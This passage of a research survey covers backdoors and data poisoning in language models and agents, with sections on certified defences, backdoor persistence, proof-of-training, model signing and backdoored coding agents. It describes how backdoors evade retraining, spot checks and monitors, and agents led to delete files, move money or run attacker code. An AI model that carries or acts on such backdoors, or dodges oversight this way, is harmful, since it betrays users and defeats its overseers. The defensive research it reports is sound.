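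Later methods, such as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), refine the scheme, but there may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the best learner needs n clean samples to get an input right, no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N. For a learner that needs 1,000 clean samples and a dataset of 50,000, the limit would be about 50 poisoned samples. If the conjecture holds, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the sub-models learn as efficiently as possible.

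### Voting with language models

Voting takes a lot of compute for large language models. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 sub-models, even if they all agreed on every answer. Each would train on only 1/500 of the text, and the developer would have to run all 500 to produce each token. Guarantees are also harder to give for generated text than for single labels, because an attacker who changes one token may change every later one. A guarantee for each token that assumes the earlier tokens are fixed therefore does not cover the whole answer.

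*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) separates two guarantees. *Stability* means that the attacker cannot change the output at all, and *validity* means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often the guarantee that matters, since many changes of wording are harmless, and it is also easier to provide. Suppose 500 sub-models vote for one next word, 400 for a harmless synonym and 100 for a harmful word. About 50 poisoned samples are enough to make the synonym win, but making the harmful word win takes 234, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the other words.

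With this method, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee that an AI agent's tool calls would be valid when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. In models trained on human preferences, they could guarantee stability for eight tokens. When they tested practical backdoor attacks on an ensemble of 20 sub-models, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. They describe the time needed to generate an answer as an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes generation faster but weakens the guarantees.

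The guarantees cover only data used after pretraining. If the sub-models all start from one pretrained model that already has a backdoor, they will all inherit it and may all vote for the attacker's answer. Voting therefore does not yet protect against the 250 poisoned web pages in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

### A network that training cannot change

A buyer who has only a finished model could train it further on clean data, hoping to disrupt any backdoor. The usual method is gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

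Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can make further training useless as a defence. The attacker can rebuild any network N with yes-or-no outputs as a network N′ that gives the same answers and that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss the buyer uses. N′ contains three copies of N and a final unit that returns the majority answer. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the final unit's weights have no effect either, because the three copies always agree. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight.

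The buyer would easily spot this network because it contains three identical copies and training has no effect on it. The buyer could then keep one copy and retrain it. The signature-based backdoor persists in a less obvious way. The signature check returns the same result on every input without a valid signature, so in most natural versions the gradient for its weights is zero. Training on clean data can change the rest of the network while leaving the check intact.

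### When further training removes a backdoor

The best-known experiments on language models are in *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024. Anthropic later tested its probes on the same backdoored models. The hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, as Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Adversarial training was meant to provoke the bad behaviour and train it away, but it may instead have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

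Later results are more mixed. In Souly and colleagues' small test, backdoors from pretraining did not survive post-training, while those that Hu and colleagues planted with far more poison survived a complete training process. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain the difference. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well. Let G_b be its gradient and G_c the gradient of the loss on clean data. After one step of clean training with step size η,

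new L ≈ L − η · (G_b · G_c).

Suppose a model has only two weights, with G_b = (3, 1) and η = 0.01. If G_c is (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and the backdoor loss falls by 0.04, so clean training strengthens the backdoor. If G_c is (−1, 1), the product is −2 and the loss rises by 0.02. If G_c is (−1, 3), the product is zero and the backdoor hardly changes. The effect depends on how the clean data relate to the backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the backdoor cannot calculate. The formula describes a single small step, so it does not predict the result of a long training run.

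#### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang and colleagues tried to remove unknown backdoors from agents built from Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made an agent delete files, transfer money or change a password when it encountered a trigger such as a certain city or language. The defender, who knows neither the trigger nor the action, first trains the agent to have a second backdoor with a known trigger. The defender then trains the agent to behave normally when that trigger appears, in the hope that this will remove the original backdoor too.

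In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In about 19% of cases the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action, in 10% the original backdoor partly survived, and in 15% it was intact. It never remained intact when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. In the runs with detailed scores, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases when the researchers trained the agent to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to mention the trigger and refuse the malicious action.

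An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four backdoors, the first step erased only 36% of them. Even when the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained against it directly, the other backdoors still worked at least 5% of the time in 8 of 60 measurements. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the middle layers of a model that had stopped misbehaving, though these do not show that the backdoor could return.

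These results are encouraging for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, but they come from one model and from backdoors that nobody had designed to withstand this treatment. They also do not show that the second backdoor is necessary, because the experiments did not compare the strategy with an equal amount of ordinary training on clean data. *P2P* (2025) uses a related idea while fine-tuning on suspect data, adding a controllable backdoor to override any that an attacker has planted.

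### TrojAI's results

TrojAI added mitigation to its programme in 2022. Reese and colleagues scored mitigation methods by fidelity, the fraction by which the attack's success rate falls multiplied by the fraction of normal accuracy that remains. If mitigation cuts the success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model with no backdoor, only the accuracy term counts, so a method that damages clean models gets a low score.

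The table shows results for three methods on classifiers of street signs.

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the weights (pruning) | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for the last method. Pruning did the most damage to models without backdoors. The other two methods use a separate network that compares the model's activations on each input with those on 300 reference images. The developers trained that network on 288 models, half of which had backdoors triggered by small patches, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the methods work on other kinds of trigger. The best method still left 7% of attacks working.

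Another TrojAI method, selective amnesia, changes the model itself. It first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both its normal task and any backdoor, then restores the normal task using a small set of correct labels. This requires no knowledge of the trigger. Its developers report better results than earlier defences on images and text, but there is no proof that it always removes the backdoor.

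Comparisons between such methods can mislead. *TARE* (2026) argues that whether a defence removes a backdoor depends on the setting as well as the method, and recommends running every defence on an unpoisoned but otherwise identical model. In its tests on CIFAR images, removing the backdoor appeared to lower accuracy by 2.51 percentage points, but only about 0.02 points came from the removal itself. The rest was damage that the defences also did to clean models. In one series of tests, this damage shrank to zero as the defender got more clean data.

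Reese and colleagues conclude that mitigation can reduce the threat, but that completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is "still unsolved". After any of these treatments, the defender cannot be certain the model is clean.

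## Proving which data and procedure produced a model

Instead of inspecting Snoogle's classifier, the bank can ask Snoogle to prove how it made the classifier. Snoogle would have to show that a stated training program, run on stated data with stated random numbers, produces the weights it delivered. With such a proof, the bank would know that Snoogle had not edited the weights afterwards, added secret applications to the data or rigged the random numbers.

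The bank could check this by repeating the entire training run, but then it would not need Snoogle. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get most of that assurance with much less work.

### Checkpoints and spot checks

The simplest scheme uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same fingerprint. Snoogle commits itself to a file without revealing it by handing over the file's fingerprint.

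1. Snoogle hashes every training example and gives the bank the fingerprints and the training program.
2. The two sides fix a random seed, a number from which the program derives the starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. Snoogle trains the classifier and saves all the weights at regular intervals. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
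4. Snoogle hands over the fingerprints of all the checkpoints, so it can no longer change them.
5. The bank picks segments at random. For each one, Snoogle supplies the two checkpoints and the examples, and the bank re-runs the training from the first checkpoint to see whether it arrives at the second.
6. The bank confirms that the first checkpoint of the run follows from the seed and that the last one is the classifier it received.

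Suppose Snoogle has falsified 1% of 10,000 segments. A randomly picked segment has a 99% chance of not being falsified, so the chance of finding no falsified segments in 300 picks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank therefore has about a 95% chance of catching Snoogle by re-running 3% of the training.

If Snoogle falsifies only one segment, the same 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it, and the bank would have to re-run 9,500 segments to reach 95%. One segment may be enough for Snoogle, because the 250 poisoned documents in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models totaled roughly 420,000 tokens, and a segment of a language model's training can contain hundreds of millions. Snoogle could also use one false segment to swap in a different model's weights, then train honestly from there.

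### Proof of training data

Researchers first proposed records of this kind in 2021, under the name "proof of learning", to settle disputes over who owns a model. For that purpose, forging a record only has to take more computation than honest training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof of training data. The verifier must accept an honest record with high probability and reject a record that names the wrong dataset, even if the forger has more computing power than the training took. The paper offers practical tests for this but does not prove that they are sufficient.

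Their first tool is a seed that depends on the data:

s = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r ),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer picks. Without this rule, Snoogle could declare the finished weights to be its "random" starting point, or craft examples that push the weights wherever it likes. With it, changing one character of one example changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the data, so Snoogle can't tailor an example to the weights that the example will meet.

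The seed also limits backdoors planted through the random numbers alone, which a proof of correct training would otherwise miss. Snoogle still has some choice, because it can try other values of r or move a comma in one application until it likes the result. But suppose it wants 1,200 hidden units to fit a secret pattern, and each has an independent 50% chance of fitting by luck. The probability that all of them fit is 2⁻¹²⁰⁰, so retrying is hopeless. The bank could remove the remaining choice by picking r itself after Snoogle has committed to the data.

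#### A test based on temporary overfitting

Re-running segments is expensive, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test to apply to all of them. They found that language models briefly remember the examples they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

If the average held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on d falls from 3.1 to 2.8 during a segment, M rises from 0.1 to 0.4. This rise is typically largest in the segment that contained d and then fades, and it will not appear in a checkpoint that Snoogle invented.

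The test also puts an upper bound on how much of the declared data the trainer could have skipped. The bound uses a threshold for the rise in memorisation, set so that 10% of held-out examples fall below it. F is the share of declared examples that fall below the same threshold. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If Snoogle skipped a share κ of the segment, F is therefore at least 0.1κ. If F is 0.5%, Snoogle skipped at most about 5%.

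Choi and colleagues tried four attacks on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments.

| Attack | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Joining two separate training runs | a jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over that jump | no rise in memorisation |
| Skipping some of the declared data | too many examples with a low rise |
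| Adding undeclared data | re-running the segment |

Running the new tests on 1% of the data takes 1.3% as much compute as the training. The tests do not help against added data, because the verifier can't test for examples it doesn't know about. In one segment, an unusually large change in the weights showed that it should be re-run, and re-running it revealed 5% extra data of a different kind. But the change may not be unusually large if Snoogle skips as much data as it adds.

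Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, because it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments or small edits to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the trainer does not know the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that Choi and colleagues tested the attacks only one at a time.

Statistical checks on training records have failed before. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) presents a forged record that matched an honest one on five of the six properties checked by an earlier scheme. The sixth property, the largest change between checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in honest records, but it was 0.021 in the honest record and 0.019 in the forgery.

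### Honest machines that disagree

Re-running a segment of training can fail to confirm an honest report of the data and procedure, because two machines can get different results from the same calculation. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. In a common 16-bit format, 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 gives 1 when worked from left to right. If the machine adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result back to −65,504, and the total is 0.

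Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) entry by entry and added the products. The exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip returned 0.0020, and its L40S chip returned 0. Over a long training run, such differences can lead to noticeably different weights.

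The bank therefore has to accept a re-run that ends close to the claimed checkpoint. If the weights move 10 units during a segment and the bank tolerates a discrepancy of 3%, Snoogle can push them up to about 0.3 units in any direction, in every segment. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) concludes that nobody understands this hardware noise well enough to set the tolerance safely, and that proving a verification method optimal would require solving open problems in learning theory.

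Another approach is to remove the noise. *Verde* (2025) presents RepOps, a software library that makes every type of chip do the arithmetic in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They also made the order of the data independent of the number of machines, and calculated each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can download the data and checkpoints, repeat a training step on an ordinary computer, and get exactly the same bits, so the check needs no tolerance in which an attacker could hide a small change to the model.

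No single auditor can repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many people to check different steps. The run has roughly 85,000 steps of about 4.7 million tokens each. If volunteers picked steps at random, covering them all would take nearly a million checks (85,000 × ln 85,000), but if steps were assigned, it would take only 85,000. Checking every step would catch cheating even if it were confined to one step.

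Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard software. Donaghy and colleagues also describe RepOps as proprietary, so auditors who cannot inspect it have to trust that its arithmetic is correct. With Hawkeye, the trainer can keep its fast software because the auditor uses an ordinary processor to reproduce exactly the matrix multiplications of three generations of Nvidia chips. Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, so the auditor needs other tools for the remaining operations.

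### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In all these schemes, somebody other than the trainer has to see the data and the weights. Donaghy and colleagues published theirs, but a lender can't publish its customers' applications. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer doesn't need such a cluster and can prove to the verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing anything else about the private inputs.

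Many of these proofs rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a large sum without adding it up. For example, Snoogle might claim that the values of f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy at the four points where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 9.

1. Snoogle sends the sum over y alone, g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) = 7x + 1. The bank checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
2. The bank picks a random x, such as 5. The claim is now that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = g(5) = 36.
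3. Snoogle sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 16y + 10. The bank checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The bank picks a random y, such as 4, and checks that f(5, 4) = h(4) = 74.

If Snoogle had falsely claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so unless the bank picked that point, Snoogle would have to defend another false claim. Real systems pick from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers. Doubling the number of terms adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The entries of a matrix product are sums of this kind, and matrix products make up most of the computation in training. In the zero-knowledge version, a commitment hides f, and Snoogle proves f's value at the final point.

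The verifier has little work to do, but the prover has to account for every intermediate number computed during training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier.

Two later systems prove the fine-tuning of language models. Both reduce computation by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step on a single training example, for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Preparing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and verification took under 4 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. Its system also proves that every example came from a dataset the trainer had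 committed to, and it combines the proofs of all the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than 0.2 seconds to verify.

At those speeds, proving one pass through Akgül and colleagues' main dataset (200,000 examples in batches of 64) one step at a time would take 15 to 27 hours. That is feasible, but the figures are hard to compare with others because Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list the model's size as not reported. They also put the computation needed to prove a zkLoRA step at about 1,000 times that needed to run it. If the same ratio held for pretraining, a month-long run would take more than 80 years to prove on the same hardware.

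Proofs of fine-tuning don't cover the frozen weights. If the original model has a backdoor, Snoogle can fine-tune it honestly, prove every step, and deliver a model that still has the backdoor.

To avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained, Liang and colleagues have the trainer prove how well the finished model predicts certain texts. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to the test. The operations they measured took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof covers only the model's performance on the chosen texts, so a model with a backdoor that no feasible test can reveal would pass.

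### Training Witnesses

A much cheaper method keeps a record of every update and replays a few at random. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, run a recording program alongside the training. For each update, the program does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights, of the batch of data and of the optimiser state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps).
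2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It uses a hash of these entries to decide whether to replay the update, which happens 1% of the time.
4. If so, it recomputes the update and compares the results.

Each entry in the record also contains a hash of the one before, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The verifier can check the finished record without training anything.

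Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the program first compresses them by taking weighted sums along random directions. With three weights and the direction (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), it would record 0.6w₁ + 0.64w₂ + 0.48w₃. Changing one weight changes this sum, so a hidden change must involve at least two weights. With 100 random directions, it must involve at least 101 weights in the same row of a matrix. Changes to that many weights are easier to catch because the replays also compare individual weights.

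Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. They report that it detects undeclared data with near certainty in any amount that earlier research had found effective for poisoning.

That result applies to attacks spread evenly over the run. Replaying each update with probability 1% catches at least one of k falsified updates with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ. For 250 poisoned documents in 250 different updates, that probability is 92%. If Snoogle put all 250 documents into a single update, it would be 1%, the same weakness that the bank's spot checks had. A backdoor learned in one update might fade during later training, but Snoogle could put the documents in the last update.

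#### Proving that data were not used

A complete record can also show that the trainer did not use a particular text. The program stores a fingerprint of every run of consecutive tokens of a certain length, so a verifier can look up any text at least that long. If the text's fingerprints are missing and the record rules out undeclared updates, the model did not train on that text. The lookup finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase. Choi and colleagues' tests can't establish that a text was left out, because they only check for signs that the declared data were used.

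#### What the verifier has to trust

The recording program runs on the trainer's own machines, where a dishonest trainer could try to reverse-engineer it. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to protect its secret signing keys, and they assume without proof that the trainer cannot extract the keys or change the program's behaviour. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption, but would be slower. Xia and colleagues mention secure chips as another fast option, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer.

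The verifier must also limit the trainer's attempts. A cheat spread over 300 updates escapes detection about one time in 20, so Snoogle could repeat the run until the replays missed the cheat. To prevent this, the recording program generates a new random number for each run, and the verifier allows only one attempt per number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

### What a perfect proof would leave open

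Even if all these obstacles disappeared and Snoogle could prove every step of the training with little computation, including the choice of random numbers, the bank would know only that Snoogle had not secretly tampered with the training. The declared data could still be poisoned. If an outsider had slipped poisoned applications into the file, Snoogle would have trained on them as promised, and the proof would be valid. The same is true of a language model trained on a poisoned web page. Donaghy and colleagues likewise note that their audit lets an auditor be certain of what went into a model but does not remove the model's biases.

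The proof helps the bank because the bank can now examine the dataset, rather than only the weights, which may hide a backdoor that no efficient inspector can find. Pichler and colleagues rank examining the dataset as no harder than inspecting the weights. Any poisoned samples must be somewhere in the declared data, but finding a few hundred of them among billions of documents is still as difficult as the filtering problem, because it is the same task.

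A zero-knowledge proof makes this harder because it hides the data that the bank would want to examine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a partial solution called ZkAudit. The trainer first proves that the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. For instance, they could find out how many examples contain a suspicious phrase without reading the examples, but they would need to know which phrase to ask about.

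A verified record becomes more useful when somebody discovers an attack later. If researchers identify a poisoned page two years after the bank bought its model, the bank can check the record to see whether the page was in the training data, without having to find the backdoor.

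## Relying on signed records and trusted suppliers

Proofs of training are still too slow or too new for most buyers, so they have to trust the people who made their model. Programmers have long been in the same position. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which describes a backdoor that nobody could find by reading source code.

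Thompson altered a compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable file (a binary). He added a rule that made the compiler insert a backdoor whenever it translated Unix's login program, so that the program accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this rule, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both rules whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete both rules from the source. This left the source of both programs clean, but the compiler still put the rules into every new compiler binary and the backdoor into every new login binary.

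A harmless example in the lecture shows how a binary can contain something that its source does not. A programmer tells the compiler once that the code for a certain character is 11. After that, the source can define the character as itself, because the binary already contains the number. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Writing your own compiler isn't enough, since the backdoor could be in the chip's built-in instructions, where it would be even harder to detect.

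### Compiling twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a method, which Wheeler first published in 2005, for detecting Thompson's backdoor. Suppose a company supplies the source S of a compiler and a binary B, which it says is the result of compiling S with itself. A sceptic also has a second compiler, T, from somebody else.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B₁, should behave as S describes, but its bytes differ from B's because T translates code in its own way.
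2. Compile S again, this time with B₁, to get B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with B, byte by byte.

If B faithfully implements its source, B and B₁ behave identically, so they produce the same output from the same source, and B₂ equals B. If B contains Thompson's rules, B₂ lacks them and doesn't match B. The second compiler can be slow and have other faults, as long as it doesn't contain a matching backdoor, so an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. A match shows that the source accurately describes the binary, but somebody still has to read the source to see whether it is harmless.

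A model's training program and data correspond to the source, and its weights correspond to the binary. The bank could hire a second company to repeat Snoogle's training and check whether it gets the same weights. This costs as much as the original training and works only if training gives identical results on different machines, which most training doesn't. Training for the OPEN-1B language model does, but anyone who repeats it with the same proprietary arithmetic library doesn't have an independent "compiler" in Wheeler's sense.

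Even an exact match between the two companies' weights would prove less than it would for a compiler, because a few programmers can read a compiler's source, but nobody can read the 400 billion tokens used to train OPEN-1B. If some of that text were poisoned, both companies would train the same backdoor into their weights, which would still match exactly.

### What each record establishes

Suppliers can provide several kinds of record that cost far less than repeating the training.

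To sign a model, the supplier hashes every file in it and signs the list of hashes. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that does this. If the signature is valid, nobody has changed the files since the key holder signed them.

That rules out a real danger. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The attack requires no training, only permission to change the stored weights, which an attacker could get through a stolen account or a compromised storage system. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) points out that companies that build their own models are therefore exposed too. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique. Its researchers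 found that AI agents could spot the altered weights when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison.

A hash can show that a model has changed, but not how. Legitimate fine-tuning changes every hash, so the buyer has to compare the weights directly. According to Pogorelec, fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update.

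A valid signature does not show that the model was clean when the supplier signed it. Snoogle can sign a backdoored classifier, and the signature will be valid. A familiar name also does not guarantee that the supplier approved a release. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two malicious versions of Microsoft's software for building agents appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, in November 2026. They stole login credentials as soon as Python started. The attack used ordinary malware rather than a tampered model, but it came through a channel that developers normally trust.

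A **bill of materials** lists the components of an AI product, such as the base model, datasets and software packages. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search its bills of materials for every product that used it. But the list contains only what the supplier declares, so Snoogle could leave out the poisoned applications or list them under the name of a harmless dataset.

A signed record can identify the exact version of a dataset by its hash. Anyone with a copy can then check that it matches the version other people reviewed. The hash doesn't show how carefully those people looked, and a reviewer who relied on the filters described earlier could have missed the poisoned data.

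The same limit applies to the add-ons that agents install. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), one malicious entry in a shared registry can reach every agent that automatically installs from it. Checking hashes doesn't help, because the file is exactly the one the registry published. The harm comes from the agent following the instructions in the file.

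**Hardware attestation.** A secure chip hashes a program as it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The bank can then check that Snoogle's machine ran the agreed training program. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof of the training run. But the program may still have read poisoned data, or taken its "random" numbers from a file that Snoogle prepared. The bank also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Snoogle keeps the machine in its own building, where it can try to extract the key.

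### Between review and download

Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the captions and web addresses of about 400 million pictures, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. A picture can change between the day somebody reviews it and the day a developer downloads it, perhaps years later.

If a dataset lists only the web addresses of its pictures, the pictures can change between a reviewer's check and a developer's download. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some of the addresses in the LAION-400M dataset were on domains whose registration had lapsed, so a new owner could have put different pictures there. They called this split-view poisoning, because the reviewer and the developer see different versions of the data. They calculated that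 controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost $60.

To guard against a domain's new owner swapping the pictures, the dataset's maintainers can store a hash of each picture next to its address. The developer then hashes each downloaded picture and discards any that don't match. The new owner could only pass this check with a different picture that has the same hash, which nobody can feasibly make. But the check also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or recompressed, so the usable dataset shrinks as the web changes.

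A hash can't help if the data is already poisoned when the maintainers hash it. Carlini and colleagues also examined datasets built from regular snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers often remove a malicious edit within minutes, but if the snapshot is taken before then, the edit stays in the dataset permanently. Hashing the snapshot would only ensure that every developer gets the same poisoned text. Possible remedies are to take snapshots at unpredictable times or to hold back recent edits until volunteers have had time to check them.

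### Official advice and the risk to coding agents

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published guidance called *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to track where their data came from, check it against hashes, and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. It also discusses both timing problems that Carlini and colleagues described.

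In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues write that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with run-time filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring. They also consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and pre-trained models it depends on.

The other layers matter for coding agents, for example, because these agents run commands on a user's computer, often with all of the user's permissions. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report published on November 12, discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that report, measured the danger in two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download)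 with 4 and 9 billion parameters. In its scenario, someone fine-tunes a public model, plants a backdoor, and publishes the result as an improved version.

The final backdoors worked in 96.2% of tests on the smaller model and 83.8% on the larger one. Extra training on ordinary coding tasks, meant to restore the models' skills, left the backdoors almost unchanged. On two coding benchmarks, the larger model scored about four and seven points below its clean version, partly because it ran out of time more often. The smaller model beat its clean version on the first benchmark, 35.6% to 31.0%, and was two points behind on the second. A developer choosing by benchmark scores could therefore sometimes pick a backdoored model.

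A buyer who tests a model with the right trigger can still miss a backdoor by running the model in the wrong harness. An agent's harness is the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its requests. Syros and colleagues made versions whose backdoors were tied to one harness. In that harness, the trigger worked 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger, but it never worked in a different harness.

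Syros and colleagues recommend checking a model's provenance and testing it in the harness where it will run. They also recommend isolating the agent and giving it access only to the tools it needs. Microsoft, in its advice on edited neurons, also recommends restricting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. These restrictions limit the damage from a backdoor that every check has missed, whoever planted it.

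The models in the main experiments mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before they acted, so an operator who monitored the reasoning might have noticed it. But Syros and colleagues point to other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked completely harmless.

### Judging a model by its country of origin

Some politicians want to restrict models according to where their developers are based. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring an AI bill of materials, and setting a standard for where models come from (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*).

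Much of the chairs' argument concerns economic dependence, the spread of hacking capabilities and other matters besides backdoors. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committee warns that models would be harder to trace than equipment, because people can download, adapt and rename them, then build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

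If inspection cannot settle whether a model has a backdoor, the maker's motives and the pressure a government can put on the maker are relevant evidence. In the earlier example, a clean scan reduced the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 1.3%, roughly an eightfold reduction. If one supplier were 100 times as likely as another to plant a backdoor, the bank would learn more from knowing the supplier than from the scan. But TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attacks in public repositories, so there is little data for estimating such a ratio for any country.

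Matsuoka entirely rejects judging a model by its country of origin, treating origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a technical category of risk. This goes a little too far, since a government's power over a developer matters. But country of origin is a crude proxy for the risk of a backdoor, which can come from the original developer, someone who later fine-tunes, merges or compresses the model, a compromised download service, or an outsider who poisons the training data. A model supplied by an American company can carry these risks too.

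Trusted suppliers employ people who might be bribed or threatened, and they train on scraped text. The agents that Hu and colleagues built got their backdoors from such text, so a company could ship a backdoored model without any of its staff doing anything wrong.

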